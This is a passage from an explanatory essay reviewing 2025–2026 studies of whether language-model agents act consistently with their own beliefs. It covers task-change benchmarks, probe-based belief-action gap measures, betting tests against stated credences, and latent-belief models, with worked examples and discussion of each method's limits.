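An agent carrying out a task also has to notice when its plan no longer works. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 227 simulated tasks that change partway through. For example, an agent sets out to buy the cheapest flight, and the prices change before it buys one. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user.

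The best model Hui and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39 per cent of the tasks. The four models they also tested on versions without the changes all did better on those versions. In some failed attempts, agents kept following the old plan. One, for example, repeatedly tried a route after something had blocked it. Hui and colleagues call this "stale-state execution" and consider it a dominant failure. Other agents noticed that something was wrong but misjudged the cause, or changed their plan without checking that the new one had worked, so the low score reflects several weaknesses.

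Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of a change more directly in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. Their system, AGNI, starts from a successful attempt at a computer task, identifies an assumption the attempt depended on, and makes it false. For instance, if the agent saved its work in a particular folder, AGNI might make that folder read-only. AGNI leaves the instructions unchanged and keeps the altered task only if the original solution fails and another solution works.

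| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Average of all seven models | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

These results are for 140 pairs of tasks. On two other sets, scores fell by an average of 26.0 and 16.5 points. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but much worse on the altered ones, so skill at a familiar task does not reliably predict how well a model adapts. GPT-5.5's scores may overstate its ability, because Singh and colleagues used it to build the tasks and kept only those it had solved at least once.

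A drop in the score does not by itself show that an agent is irrational. Until the agent tries to save its work, it has no evidence that the folder is read-only, so it is simply mistaken, as Lois was about her fish. Once it has seen the error message, it has a reason to change its plan. The score may also drop because the altered tasks take more work. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version of each task, in which they told the agents about the change but not how to deal with it. The agents regained a substantial part of the lost performance, so some of the difficulty was in recognising the change. When they weren't told, they had often come across evidence of the change but failed to work out what was wrong.

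### Splitting an error into two parts

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, try to measure how far an agent's action falls short of what would be best given its own beliefs and values. Their agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, moved around a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On each turn it saw the whole grid, wrote out some reasoning and chose left, right, up or down. They recorded 200 attempts, totalling 3,194 moves.

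They estimated the agent's beliefs with probes, which gave a probability for each cell the agent might be in, for whether it had the key, and for whether the door was open. They estimated its values from its choices, using inverse reinforcement learning. This method assumes that the agent tends to move to states it values more, and searches for the values that make its actual moves most probable.

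Let v(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from state s, and let E stand for the expected value, given the agent's credences about which state it is in. If the agent chooses action a, then:

- belief-action gap = max E[v(s, b)] − E[v(s, a)]
- value of knowing the state = E[max v(s, b)] − max E[v(s, b)]

In both lines, "max" means the highest value for any available action b. The belief-action gap is what the agent loses by not choosing the best action given its beliefs. The value of knowing the state is what it would gain by learning the exact state before choosing. The two add up to the agent's total expected regret.

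Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.8 that it is in cell X and 0.2 that it is in cell Y, and can go up or right.

| Action | Value if in X | Value if in Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Right | 4 | 9 | 5.0 |

The agent goes right.

1. Going up has an expected value of 8 and going right has 5, so the belief-action gap is 3.
2. An agent that knew its cell would go up from X and right from Y. On average this is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9, or 9.8, so the value of knowing the state is 9.8 − 8, or 1.8.
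3. The total regret is 9.8 − 5, or 4.8, which is the sum of the two.

If the agent had gone up, its belief-action gap would have been zero, and its regret of 1.8 would have come entirely from not knowing where it was. If it goes right and turns out to be in Y, it made the better move by luck, but the gap is still 3.

Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the agent made after reasoning with the moves it made when they forced it to answer at once.

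| Average per move | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap fell by about 43 per cent. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring an agent's actions closer to its beliefs without giving it a better idea of where it is.

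### What could make the gap fall

The gap can also shrink if the agent's behaviour stays the same but the estimate of its beliefs becomes vaguer. Suppose the probes in the example had given 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y. Going up and going right would then both be worth 6, so going right would leave no gap. The value of knowing the state would rise from 1.8 to 3.6, and the total regret would fall from 4.8 to 3.6. These three changes match those in the experiment, even though the action is the same.

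The decoded beliefs became much vaguer after reasoning. On states that the probes had not met in training, their accuracy in identifying the agent's exact cell fell from 34.8 per cent before reasoning to 13.1 per cent after it. A random guess among the 39 open cells would be right 2.6 per cent of the time. But vagueness may not explain the whole fall in the gap. On the moves where every probe was correct, the gap after reasoning was 0.288 and the entropy was 1.811. On the unfamiliar states before reasoning, the beliefs were vaguer, with an entropy of 2.788, yet the gap was larger, at 0.316. This comparison is only suggestive, because Okcu and colleagues estimated the agent's values separately before and after reasoning, so the two sets may not be on the same scale.

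The agent may also have been less uncertain than the probes suggested. Its position was marked on the grid it was shown. In a check on 15 states, the model was always right about whether each neighbouring cell was blocked, while the probes got some directions wrong in up to 27 per cent of cases. If the agent knew where it was but the probes did not recover this, the "value of knowing the state" partly measures the researchers' uncertainty rather than the agent's.

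Another problem is that the values are estimated from the same kind of behaviour that they are then used to judge. If the agent had a habit of walking back and forth between two cells, the method would tend to give those cells high values, and the habit would look sensible. The method can also make an agent look less consistent than it is. On new states, the estimated values predicted 45.2 per cent of the agent's moves after reasoning and 29.2 per cent before it, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice among four directions. If the values poorly describe what the agent is trying to do, part of the apparent inconsistency comes from errors in the values.

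Three cases provide evidence that does not depend on these estimates. In each, the agent chose to walk into a wall. When Okcu and colleagues showed the model the same grid again, with varying amounts of its original reasoning, and asked whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered that it was. Newell's question about writing 5 applies well to these moves, but there were only three, from a set they had selected to study failures.

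They also stopped the agent's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move, to see how its choice developed. It typically settled on its final move about halfway through. Before that it often switched, but only 14 of 682 switches coincided with any of its reports about the current grid changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Such switching isn't necessarily a fault, since someone working out a route can change her mind about the first step without learning anything new about the map.

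### Bets against stated beliefs

If a model states its beliefs, researchers can compare them with its actions without decoding anything. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether an AI company would reach a certain revenue. They measured each model's credence both by asking for a number and by checking how strongly the model favoured "true" over "false" as its answer. They then showed the model a market price and told it to bet.

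Pal and colleagues tested whether language models bet on the side that their stated credences favoured. For example, a model with a credence of 0.6 in an event should bet against it if the market price implies 0.7, because the price is too high by the model's own estimate. No model chose the favoured side more than 79 per cent of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more often than not. In a control test with a fair coin, six of the seven models always chose the favourable side, so most of them could do this kind of reasoning in a simple case.

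But the models may have changed their beliefs between the two questions. The betting prompt included an instruction to form their own estimate first and a market price, which is evidence about the event. A model that only moved towards the price would still bet on the same side. For example, if the price is 0.7, a model that moves from 0.6 to 0.65 is still below it. A model that reasoned through the question again could end up on the other side of the price, and its bet would then match its new belief.

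The wording of the prompts may also have affected the bets. The sample prompt for the Metaculus questions includes one worked example, a bet on "yes". If some models copied that side, their bets would conflict with their credences whenever they should have bet on "no". The coin test would not have revealed this, because its prompt has an example for each side. Each model mostly chose the same side when Pal and colleagues changed the goal it was supposed to maximize, but either a stable new belief or a habit of copying would explain that.

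### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. For each case they used 16 prompts. In three they asked how likely something was, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

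They then supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z). The constants α and β, which they estimated separately for each prompt, determine how high z must be before the model tends to say yes and how sharply it switches. Smolin and Wilder worked out z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

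For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They were much less accurate for weaker models. For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability was over 90 per cent as useful for prediction as all the other answers together.

These results don't strictly contradict those of Pal and colleagues, because the two groups tested no models in common, and Smolin and Wilder's included newer and more capable ones, such as GPT-5.6 Terra. Pal and colleagues' comparison of seven models suggests that capability matters, though seven is too few to be sure. The better forecasters tended to bet closer to their beliefs, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.64 in three versions of the test but only 0.11 in the fourth.

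The measures also differ, so the same behaviour can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a model gets four offers of a bet worth taking whenever its credence is above one third.

| Model's credence | Should it accept? | Does it accept? | Consistent with its credence? | Predicted by a threshold of 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 0.6 | yes | no | no | yes |
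| 0.8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A test like Pal and colleagues' would score the model as inconsistent half the time. Smolin and Wilder's main test would score it as perfectly predictable, because the formula can set the threshold wherever it fits best. Smolin and Wilder therefore checked the thresholds separately. They described the same decision as a bet, as a required level of probability, and as a balance between two kinds of error. When the prompt described a bet, weaker models often accepted only at a higher degree of belief. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the ones in its instructions, so the measure's leniency does not fully explain its good score.

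The remaining difference is in the tasks. Smolin and Wilder describe a case to the model and ask for one decision, whereas Pal and colleagues also show it a market price, which it might take as evidence. Neither task resembles finding a way through a grid or using a fact from a conversation months ago. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on STALE show that a capable model can still fail to use an update it can report. Testing GPT-5.6 Terra on Pal and colleagues' bets would help separate the model's effect from the task's.

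### Whether readable information is belief

A probe shows that a model's activations contain a piece of information, but not that the model believes it. Someone could learn the traveller's platform from the station's security recordings, but the cameras have no beliefs about trains. In the grid experiment, the text already included the agent's position, so we should expect the activations to contain at least some of that information.

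Researchers can go further by changing something inside the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes. When Guo and colleagues redirected attention, the answers changed, so attention was helping to determine them. Okcu and colleagues pushed activations in a direction associated with a particular move, but the agent switched to that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as with a random push of the same size. When they instead added a sentence to the agent's reasoning that recommended its second choice, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases, even when its first choice had a probability of at least 0.95. They acknowledge that the failed edits don't prove that the agent made no use of the information, since a different edit might have worked.

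Asking the model, like asking the traveller, may itself prompt the inference, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had already drawn it when it acted. But if the model can tell at once that a wall is in the way, it knows this in the sense that matters for irrational action, regardless of what its activations contained when it moved.

Smolin and Wilder ascribe a belief to a model because the belief predicts what the model does, much as Dennett's observer would. This method can show that a model's answers fit together well enough for talk of its beliefs to be useful. Davidson thought any believer's answers must fit together this well. The method is less suited to finding actions that conflict with belief, because their formula treats an answer that doesn't fit as random variation.

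They also found that the same model's belief can vary from run to run. When they let a model reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability, about half of the variation in its answers depended on which reasoning it had just written. The probability a model gives in one conversation may therefore differ from the one behind its bet in another. To catch a model acting against its own beliefs, a researcher should ask about them with the same reasoning in view as when it acted, as Okcu and colleagues did for the three walls. Those three moves are better evidence of such a conflict than an average gap over 3,194 moves.
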